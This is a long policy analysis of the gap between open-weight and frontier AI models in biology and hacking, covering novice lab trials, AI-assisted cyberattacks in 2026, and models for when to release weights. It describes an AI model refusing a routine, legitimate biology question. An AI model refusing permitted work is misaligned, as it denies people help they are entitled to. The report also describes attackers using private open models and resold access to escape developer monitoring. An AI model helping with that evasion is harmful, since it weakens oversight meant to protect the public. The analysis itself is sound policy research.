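CAISI's general science results suggest that GLM-5.2's knowledge was close to the frontier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, it scored 91.4%, compared with 92.9% for Mythos Preview, 95.5% for GPT-5.5 and 90.9% for Opus 4.8. All four scores are so near the maximum that the test can hardly separate the models.

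SaferAI tested biology more directly, with the tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. That estimate covers both fields together, and it can't be the time between releases, because GPT-5.5 came out less than two months before GLM-5.2. SaferAI presumably matched GLM-5.2 to an older model, which the article does not name.

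The widest comparison came in November. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the company's own open-weight model, Beam, and 12 others on four SecureBio tests:

| Test | Reference score for human experts | Best open-weight score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 59.3% | Kimi K3 |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% | Kimi K3 |
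| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 21.1% | 56.4% | GLM-5.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% | Beam |

On the molecular biology and pathogen tests, even the worst of the 13 models beat the human reference. The models also rarely refused. On World-Class Biology, where Reflection counted refusals separately, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and only one model refused more often.

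GLM-5.2, from June, scored within a point of Beam on the pathogen test and was still the best on virology in November. The newest open-weight model was therefore not reliably the best at biology, even though GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits.

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because it judged that Beam adds little to what comparable open-weight models can already do. The developer of any of the 12 other models could make the same argument about marginal risk.

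The comparison includes no closed models, so it gives no estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind them. It also leaves out 172 of the 279 virology questions because they require images, which may make open-weight models look better than they are. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests reasoning about real laboratory procedures, found that Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT models were strong on imaging tasks relative to open models. Leaving out images matters because someone whose experiment has failed may well want to show the model a photograph.

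### Willingness changes faster than knowledge

The developer of a closed model can change which questions the model answers without changing its underlying capabilities. SecureBio tracks these changes with BioTIER, a set of 542 questions sorted by risk. The highest tier covers a narrow set of topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The middle tier covers risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the lowest covers biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most models behaved consistently from early October to early November. But in early November, the share of benign questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%.

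A model can also stop refusing a task by itself from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, tested with its classifiers off, that rarely refused one especially sensitive task that its predecessor had refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every time. With the full safeguards on, the model had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have made up for the mistake. An open-weight model with the same mistake would have no second safeguard to block the task.

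### Novices at a computer

Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether models help people with little biology experience. Both used models from around mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

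*Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. The simple ratio is about 3.4, while the published 4.16 comes from a statistical model. A multiplier sounds impressive when the starting point is low, and these novices still got most questions wrong. But for a question that matters, raising the chance of a correct answer from one in twenty to one in six is a real gain.

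The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Some novices presumably overruled good answers or asked the wrong questions. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that many 2025 safeguards did not cover such questions.

### Novices in a laboratory

The other trial was much harder to run. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks, three of them core, that model parts of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

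Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The developers' classifiers were off, so safeguards don't explain the result.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

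Other results suggest a small benefit from AI. Growing cells was the easiest of the core tasks, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also finished it about six days sooner and got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked in the study. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

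Participants who used AI more, measured in tokens, did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

The obvious interpretation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. If so, better models would help novices only a little, and safeguards on their answers would protect against only a small part of the danger.

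A reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, complicates this. It examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for one core task, which began with choices people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. But many had requested several options, and only 29 used the right materials with the right method. The models had often given participants wrong advice.

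Twelve people completed that task, a success rate for the hands-on part of 21% if measured out of 56 people, or 41% out of 29. If all 60 people who had requested materials had started correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, but it still leaves a lot of room for better advice to help.

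Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. That seems likely, but nobody will know how much more until someone runs one.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also question how much protection inexperience gives. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, because more than half the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had not expected. But 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and the materials supplied.

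Newer tests show that models still struggle with the judgment that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They did better with one-sentence hints that a novice couldn't have supplied, which suggests that the models had the knowledge but didn't identify which part of it mattered.

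### Cents per answer, thousands of dollars per result

An answer to a biology question is now very cheap. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) compares several models on a legitimate research question about a laboratory technique. An expert graded the report from the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro at 85%. It cost five cents and took three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 5's report got 75% and cost $2.15. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the refusal cost about half as much as DeepSeek's complete answer. One question graded by one expert isn't enough to rank the models, but it does show how little an answer can cost.

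Completing a laboratory task costs far more than getting answers from a model, because answers are a small part of the work. Someone has to buy materials, carry out the procedure, wait, notice when it has failed, and start again. In the Active Site trial, 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. Nine of them completed the core tasks, which works out to roughly 2,500 hours per success, more than a year of full-time work. Some of that time went to the other two tasks. The heaviest AI user, by contrast, used 1.4 million tokens, which would cost $35 at an assumed price of $25 per million.

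The cost formula from the hacking sections still applies here, but labor and materials now make up most of the cost of an attempt. Suppose an ordinary laboratory procedure takes 40 hours of labor at $25 an hour, $300 of materials, and 200 AI answers at five cents each, and that a novice succeeds one time in ten.

| Invented case | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
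| Starting point | $1,310 | 10% | $13,100 |
| The answers become free | $1,300 | 10% | $13,000 |
| Better answers double the success rate | $1,310 | 20% | $6,550 |

Better answers halve the cost of the biology task, but cheaper ones reduce it by less than 1%. The rapid fall in AI prices therefore makes almost no difference here, although it brings a Firefox exploit within a hacker's budget after some months. For biology, the important date is when an unguarded model's advice becomes good enough to prevent failed work.

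The example, like the trial, leaves out the cost of a laboratory, and it treats a failed attempt as something a person can simply repeat. A hacker can try again within minutes, but in a laboratory a mistake may show up only weeks later, and a novice may not be able to tell which step caused it.

This may be why AI has helped less with lab work than with other parts of science. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the lab. If trained scientists with full access to the best models have this trouble, a novice with an open-weight model probably has more.

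### Whether there is a biology lag in months

No public source gives a reliable current figure. The gpt-oss comparison implies a little under four months on SecureBio's tests in August 2025, but the comparison is over a year old and used a model given millions of dollars' worth of extra training. SaferAI's estimate of a "few months" is more recent but too vague to use. CAISI estimated how far behind GLM-5.2 was in other abilities but not in biology, and Reflection tested no closed models.

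Open-weight models probably trail frontier models by a few months in answering biology questions, as they do in general ability. METR notes that scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together across fields. The lag could be longer for help with images or with an experiment that has gone wrong in an unfamiliar way.

Even with better data, months may be a poor unit for the lag in biology, because the lag is hard to measure when closed models improve little. SecureBio found mixed changes between earlier models and GPT-6.2 Astra, with no distinct step up in biology. If closed models gain one point a month on a test, and the measured difference between two models could be off by five points, the lag could be off by five months in either direction.

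None of these figures would measure the lag for the complete task. That would require repeating the laboratory trial, with one group given a guarded frontier model's full abilities and another given an open-weight model. Even the strongest models of mid-2025 made no clear difference to completion, so open-weight models had no lead to close at that point, but the frontier models of late 2026 may have one.

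### What a short lag in answers means for safeguards

Trials are too slow to warn anyone in time. Active Site ran the last session of its trial on August 22, 2025, and the results came out almost six months later, on February 18, 2026. By then, open-weight models had matched o3, one of the models in the trial, on SecureBio's tests. METR counts four new frontier models released while the trial was running, in a post by one of the trial's co-authors.

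Time is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, but it took four people over a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. It adds that this works only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release. A developer releasing open weights would have to run the trial before release, and one that waits a year for the results will have fallen well behind its competitors.

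Answers may matter most to people who already have laboratory skills, rather than to novices. Skilled people lack less of what the task requires, so a correct answer removes a larger share of what is left. For someone like the lone graduate researcher in the Tsinghua taxonomy, the lag for the whole task could be nearly as short as the lag in answers. Active Site's trial provides little evidence about this because it excluded such people, and METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run.

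In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift for novices. They evidently thought that much of the danger depends on something other than novices' laboratory skills. These opinions are uncertain, as the same forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% and 27% for the trial, and the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

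If answers are only part of the task, controls on the other parts last longer than safeguards on models. Checks on who can obtain dangerous materials work equally well whichever model a person has used, so releasing a model's weights doesn't weaken them. Safeguards on models are then most useful where closed models still lead, such as in guiding someone through weeks of failed experiments, and on the narrow topics in BioTIER's highest tier.

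Safeguards are least useful on ordinary biology. When Claude Opus 5.5 refused a researcher's question about a routine technique, the researcher got a good answer from DeepSeek for five cents. A person with bad intentions could have done the same, so the refusal delayed a legitimate user without protecting anyone.

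## What attackers used in 2026

For hacking, unlike biology, real attacks give some evidence of whether cheap capability turned into use. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the agency on how attackers keep their costs low. They combine automated tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which software uses a model.)

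The agency calls the tools agentic offensive frameworks. A user gives a framework a goal, and it splits the goal into steps, runs hacking software, reads the results and picks the next step, often against many targets at once. Security teams used these frameworks to test their own defenses before attackers adopted them. A framework needs an AI model to make its decisions, and that model can be open-weight or closed, even if the framework itself is open-source.

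*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that every weakness in the attacks the NCSC saw was of a known kind, and that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical hacker lacked. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. But an attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The frameworks also make so many attempts that defenders can easily spot them, at least until somebody designs one that is harder to detect.

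The NCSC gave no count of attacks, named no model, and didn't separate open models from resold access. Its report came soon after less alarming ones. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported on September 22 that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that, as of November 3, experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise to match.

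One explanation is that victims take weeks to discover and report a break-in. Another is that existing hackers switched to AI, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total. In early September, FBI official Jason Bilnoski told CyberScoop of "an exponential increase in the use of AI" by criminals and governments, which fits either explanation.

### Breach reports in Japan

Japan has the best figures on the total. Companies there must report breaches of personal information to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give the commission's counts of unauthorized access:

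| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | Fewer than 200 a month | Under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| October 1 to 16, 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate of breach reports rose about fivefold from September to October. But one attack can produce many reports, because a company must report a breach even if the hackers broke into its supplier. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on one provider on November 13 that caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone produced more than the 2,094 reports the commission received from April to mid-October.

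Attackers seem to have turned toward business cloud services. A private survey counted 52 breaches at these services in November, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer, so some of the October jump may come from a change of targets. The commission's figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is higher.

The evidence that AI was used in the breaches is weak. *Double Trouble* says AI is believed to have helped with many of them, but doesn't explain the basis for that belief. The evidence that attackers used an open-weight model is even weaker. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* mentions concern about Chinese-developed AI, but this is only a suspicion, and not every Chinese model is open-weight.

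Security companies have seen a smaller rise. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 firms that reported increases in breaches of 30% to 100%. The firms blame AI for making flaws easier to find. They profit from alarm about hacking, but some said they were turning clients away for lack of staff, which seems unlikely to win them business.

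### Attacks on governments

In the US, investigators have identified the software that attackers used, so the link to AI is much firmer. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It didn't name the attackers or the agencies they attacked (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). A few days earlier CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agentic frameworks. It gave no count and didn't separate attempts from break-ins.

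The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes two campaigns. In one, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state used AI agents to try to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organizations. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization. In the other campaign, a China-based group targeted more than 200 organizations and planted malware at nine of them.

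Nine in 200 is a success rate of at most 4.5%, but an attacker who can try hundreds of targets cheaply can accept that. Humans still chose the targets and supervised the agents in both campaigns. Neither group looks like the low-resource actor with a few hundred dollars, and a state-aligned group could probably have paid skilled people instead.

An attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina comes closer. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the attacker just identified the target and asked the model for a way in. The agent found and exploited a common type of website flaw within 90 minutes. Johnson doesn't report who the attacker was or what the attack cost, but the instructions evidently took little skill.

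Loui's remarks also provide the most specific link between an open-weight family and real attacks. CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. With good supporting software, even readily available open models such as DeepSeek's can become powerful hacking tools, and Loui said older models had worked well enough for many attackers. These are one company's general observations, not a count of attacks by model.

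The attacks with the strongest claim to autonomy hit Taiwanese government agencies over four days in July. The Israeli AI company Dream published its investigation in August. According to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), the agents mapped 21 systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) lists the justice ministry and the nuclear safety agency among the targets.

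The head of Taiwan's internet registry believed the AI-driven hacking campaign against Taiwan was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the use of AI but not full automation, describing a "hybrid approach" that combined AI agents with conventional methods. It also said the agencies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

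Dream found that the hackers had built their system from open-source agents. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* calls the attack "fully open source" and mentions eight AI models. If "fully open source" includes the models, this is the clearest known use of open weights against a government. Z.ai hadn't yet announced GLM-5.3, so the attackers can't have used it unless they had early access.

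### Why 1.4% can still mean more exploited flaws

A figure from VulnCheck, the security company that criticized Glasswing, seems to suggest the opposite. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

Although the share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady at about 1.4%, the number roughly doubled, from about 700 of 50,000 flaws to about 1,400 of 100,000. The final number may be higher, since attackers have had only weeks to use the flaws recorded in the autumn.

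Twice as many exploited flaws doesn't mean twice as much harm, however, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. The figure is also a poor measure of the attacks the NCSC described. The number of newly exploited flaws doesn't rise when an attacker uses a three-year-old flaw against ten times as many organizations, and it doesn't include forgotten keys, which aren't recorded software flaws.

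VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase in recorded flaws, and defenders found many of the additional ones. Each flaw that defenders find and fix before attackers learn of it raises the total and lowers the exploited share. An unchanged share is therefore consistent with attackers exploiting many more flaws while defenders also find many more.

### Resold and abused access

The NCSC's mention of illegal resellers is evidence that attackers use resold access to closed models. If a model's safeguards don't block the task, this access can provide an unguarded equivalent before any open release. The agency gave no prices and didn't identify the closed models, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens with frontier models.

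Hackers had abused closed models well before the best open-weight models of 2026 existed. Saxe considers GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, the first open-weight model widely accepted as able to work through long tasks on its own. Closed models had reached that point seven months earlier with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had already published two reports on hackers who used AI agents for much of an intrusion, one of which covered an espionage campaign.

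Resold access is less durable than downloaded weights because the developer can ban the account or notice a pattern across a reseller's many customers. It still makes sense to judge a closed model's safeguards partly by how well the developer checks its customers, since a four-month lag in open weights gives little protection if a stranger can buy an account in the first week.

### Use that no developer can see

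Saxe thinks private use matters more than peak capability. A hacker who uses a closed model leaves the developer a record of methods, goals and targets, which investigators can use later even if nobody stops the attack at the time. Saxe argues that this risk held many attackers back until GLM-5.2, which they can run privately on eight high-end accelerators.

This effect is separate from refusals, as a small addition to the cost formula shows. Let *q* be the chance that the developer's records expose the attacker for each successful attack, and *L* what exposure would cost the attacker. Leaving out set-up costs:

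**full cost per success = *c* / *p* + *q* × *L***

Suppose a success costs $10 with a closed model and $40 with a privately run open-weight one. If the closed model carries a 1% chance of exposure that would cost the attacker $10,000, its full cost is $110. A cautious attacker would choose the open-weight model although it is four times as expensive to run. (These figures are invented.)

If Saxe is right, monitoring stops protecting against a task once any private model can do it well enough. That can happen long before open-weight models match frontier models, and a better closed model doesn't restore that protection.

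Private use also has limits. A commenter on Saxe's essay suggested that attackers might not have adopted DeepSeek's V4 models earlier because large models are hard to run and commercial hosts may monitor their customers. Saxe expects criminals to get around this by hosting open-weight models for one another. Running a model privately doesn't hide the attack from the victim, either. In the Argentine case, Loui knew what the attacker had asked the model to do, so somebody must have recovered the instructions.

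Public accounts probably understate how much attackers use open-weight models compared with closed ones. Anthropic could describe the misuse of its models because it saw that misuse, but developers can't see how an open-weight model is used when someone runs it on their own hardware.

The main argument against Saxe is that most attacks didn't need a model as good as GLM-5.2. The NCSC saw only familiar weaknesses, and CISA described attackers using the same tactics against the same flaws, but faster and against more organizations. None of the attacks they described required exploits like those in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. And if older DeepSeek models were good enough, attackers could have worked in private well before June.

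The free frameworks are one plausible explanation for what changed in the summer, because they reduce the set-up cost that was so large in the Firefox project. Much of the FBI's warning concerns an open-source framework released in July, and the FBI traced its malicious use to at least August. The framework disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 control pages for it on the open internet by November 24, of which 7,596 first appeared after its removal. Some of the pages belong to researchers and security teams.

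The argument about skill persuasively explains the autumn attacks, but it doesn't refute Saxe's point about monitoring. If many models are good enough for ordinary hacking, attackers can choose by price and privacy, and open-weight models do well on both.

### Why the timing can't identify a model

GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, and the NCSC's rise began in September. It is tempting to connect the two, but too much else happened at around the same time:

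| 2026 | Changes that could help attackers | Signs of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| June | GLM-5.2 | Fewer than 200 breach reports in Japan |
| July | A widely used attack framework; Kimi K3's weights | The attack on Taiwan; more than 200 reports in Japan |
| August | GLM-5.3's weights | Malicious use of the framework, at the latest |
| September | Record numbers of software fixes | The start of the NCSC's "marked rise"; 303 reports in Japan |
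| October | More copies of the framework | 830 reports in Japan in 16 days; the campaigns in the FBI's warning |

Japan's reports were already rising in July, and the attack on Taiwan took place that month, so GLM-5.3 can't have started the rise or led to the attack. It could have made a later rise steeper, but so could GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, if attackers needed a few months to learn to use them. The record number of fixes may also have contributed, since attackers can use published fixes to find vulnerabilities. These causes can reinforce each other, because a better model makes the same framework more useful.

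Part of the rise may come from better counting. Companies recognize more AI-assisted attacks once agencies tell them what to look for, and the frameworks' many attempts are easy to notice. A company might classify an attack as AI-assisted in November that it would have called ordinary in May.

In October Lambert largely stood by the view that GLM-5.3 had changed little in its first month. The NCSC's report is some evidence that something changed in the autumn, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was responsible. To show that, investigators would have to recover the attackers' software or records in many cases and publish which model each attacker used. They would also need similar figures from before August, since an attacker can connect a new model to a framework without changing anything the victim sees.

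## Models and arguments about what a delay is worth

Nobody can count the attacks that a restriction prevented, so estimates of what a delay is worth depend on assumptions about who would otherwise have had the capability and what they would have done with it. Several researchers have stated their assumptions explicitly, which makes them easier to dispute.

### Cheaper training widens access and raises the frontier

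*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) begins with the falling cost of training. In 2017, training a model to classify images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, because chips did more calculations per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer of them.

Such a fall has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Suppose training costs fall fourfold a year, roughly the image classifier's rate. A model that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in a year, and a smaller developer may then be able to afford it. But if the leading developer spends $100 million next year, it will get a model that would have cost $400 million today, so it will still be ahead.

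Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to keep reaching dangerous capabilities first, and they call the time before others follow a "critical period" for preparing defenses. But the others catch up when better performance stops being useful, because the leader then has little left to gain. This happened with reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

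A developer can also publish a model's weights, so nobody else has to train it. If training costs fall fourfold per year, the cost of a $100 million training run would take about nine years to fall to $300. A hacker with $300 doesn't have to wait that long if even one developer can afford the training and is willing to publish the weights. This is a large part of why the measured lags are months and not years.

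### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner draws a policy conclusion from the same pattern. She distinguishes two things a government might want to control. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at the time, and few companies can afford to build those models. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. That ability keeps getting cheaper, so a government trying to stop its spread has to watch more people and machines every year.

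Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the preparation window an "adaptation buffer" and argues for using it as fully as possible instead. Much of the preparation needs no AI. Governments can train the operators of critical infrastructure, plan for recovery from attacks, and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work of this kind to complement efforts to change what models can do.

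Delaying the date when attackers get a capability lengthens the buffer, and so does predicting the capability earlier. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous skill in April and attackers get an equivalent in September. Defenders then have five months to prepare. If the developer predicts the skill in January and warns them, they have eight. The release-date lag is five months in both cases, so it doesn't measure the time gained by forecasting.

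Toner doesn't promise this will be enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In Japan's tests of GLM-5.3, changing three settings raised the model's exploit score nearly fourteenfold, which gives some idea of how that could happen.

### Whom a restriction delays

A restriction can delay defenders as well as attackers. Commey built a mathematical model to find out when this makes it counterproductive. The model has three groups:

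- **Sophisticated attackers (S)**, such as state agencies and organized criminals, look for a substitute when a developer restricts a model. They may steal the weights, buy resold access or use a rival's release.
- **Defenders (D)** also look for substitutes, but often with less money and fewer routes.
- **Opportunistic attackers (O)** mostly use whatever is publicly available.

The first two groups find substitutes at rates λS and λD per year, so their average waits are 1/λS and 1/λD years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is:

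**e^(−λt)**

Suppose sophisticated attackers wait four months on average (λS = 3) and small defenders wait a year (λD = 1). After six months, 22% of the attackers and 61% of the defenders still have no substitute. If the developer had published the model at the start, they would all have had it. Publication would therefore have helped nearly three times as large a share of the defenders as of the sophisticated attackers. It would also have helped almost all the opportunistic attackers, who had no other route. (These figures are invented.)

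Access alone doesn't settle whether publication is a good idea. If the model were three times as useful to an attacker as to a defender, the attackers would gain slightly more in this example, even though fewer of them were waiting. Commey combines such considerations into one measure of welfare:

**W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I**

The integral runs from the release decision into the indefinite future. Harm depends on the gap in capability between sophisticated attackers and defenders:

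**H(t) = expected value of h(Δ(t)) + m**

**Δ(t) = Δ₀ + qS × XS(t) − (qD + η × n) × XD(t)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | Total value to society of a release policy |
| t | Years since the decision |
| ρ | Discount rate, which gives later years less weight |
| b(t) | Yearly benefit of access, including privacy and competition |
| H(t) | Expected yearly harm |
| I | One-time loss from effects that nobody can reverse, such as copied weights |
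| Δ(t), Δ₀ | Attackers' lead over defenders at time t, and before either group has the model |
| h | Function that turns the lead into harm, with large leads doing disproportionate damage |
| m | Yearly harm from opportunistic attackers |
| qS, qD | How much the model adds to each group's capability |
| XS(t), XD(t) | 1 if the group has the model or a substitute at time t, and 0 if not |
| n | How many defenders the policy reaches, and how varied they are |
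| η | How much extra protection comes from reaching more defenders |

Commey uses this to compare four policies: permanent control, a period of access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions. With the starting values, the best policy is to give selected defenders access for 1.72 years before publication. It scores −1.067 on the model's scale, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards at −1.112. Permanent control scores −1.459.

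The 1.72-year figure comes from illustrative starting values and is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allows, so it isn't a recommendation. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the defender-first period in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on how widely Commey varied the values. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

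The directional results are more dependable. Restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders, after discounting later years, if and only if λS is larger than λD. The faster those attackers find substitutes, the better publication looks compared with permanent control. But if opportunistic misuse is harmful enough, permanent control can remain better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

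Commey also calculates the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public:

**μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))**

Here μ is the yearly rate at which selected defenders finish their work and τ is the length of their exclusive access in years. If the defenders in the example above take three months on average (μ = 4) and have five months of exclusive access, the chance is 54%. Doubling the access to ten months raises it only to 57%, because by then most attackers have found a substitute. Halving the time defenders need instead raises it to 72%.

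### Lag, substitute and use

Commey doesn't use AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months as the attackers' average wait in this model (which would make λS about 1.7 to 3), because the lag runs only until somebody publishes a matching model. A particular attacker may be able to use a substitute earlier or later than that, and an attack or a fix takes further work. For example, Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, so it didn't have to wait for open weights.

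Commey's formulas also assume that each group finds substitutes independently. This assumption fits theft and resold access better than open weights, which reach everyone on the same day. After a publication like GLM-5.3's, the outcome depends on who can put the model to use sooner. Commey tested a version of the formulas that includes the time each group needs to do this. In that version, immediate publication with safeguards beat the defender-first period only when defenders put the model to use faster than sophisticated attackers did.

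### An argument in four premises

The case for placing safeguards on frontier models alone, while weaker unguarded models circulate freely, can be put as four claims:

1. The guarded model adds a capability that people otherwise lack.
2. Attackers have no substitute for it yet.
3. Defenders can act before attackers get one.
4. What defenders do continues to help afterward.

If any of these is false for some task, the restriction does little against that task.

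### Added capability

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that software security has been through a similar change before. For years, automated tools have found flaws at a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download these tools, they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models improve on these tools, but doubt that the improvement justifies extraordinary government restrictions.

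This is good evidence against restricting the search for flaws. It is weaker evidence against restricting exploit building, because crashing a program doesn't give an attacker access to it, and Mythos Preview's largest advantage over Anthropic's public models was in building exploits. The claim that frontier models add capability is weakest for routine attacks. The NCSC saw attackers in the autumn using familiar weaknesses, which didn't require a frontier model.

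### No substitute

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June 26 article in the online publication Lawfare, Uren (2026) argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires frontier models and that the safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. Uren adds that even strict safeguards on closed models achieve little, because a model can't distinguish legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. Uren says governments should instead prepare for everyone to have their own model like Mythos 5 by improving security in public and private systems.

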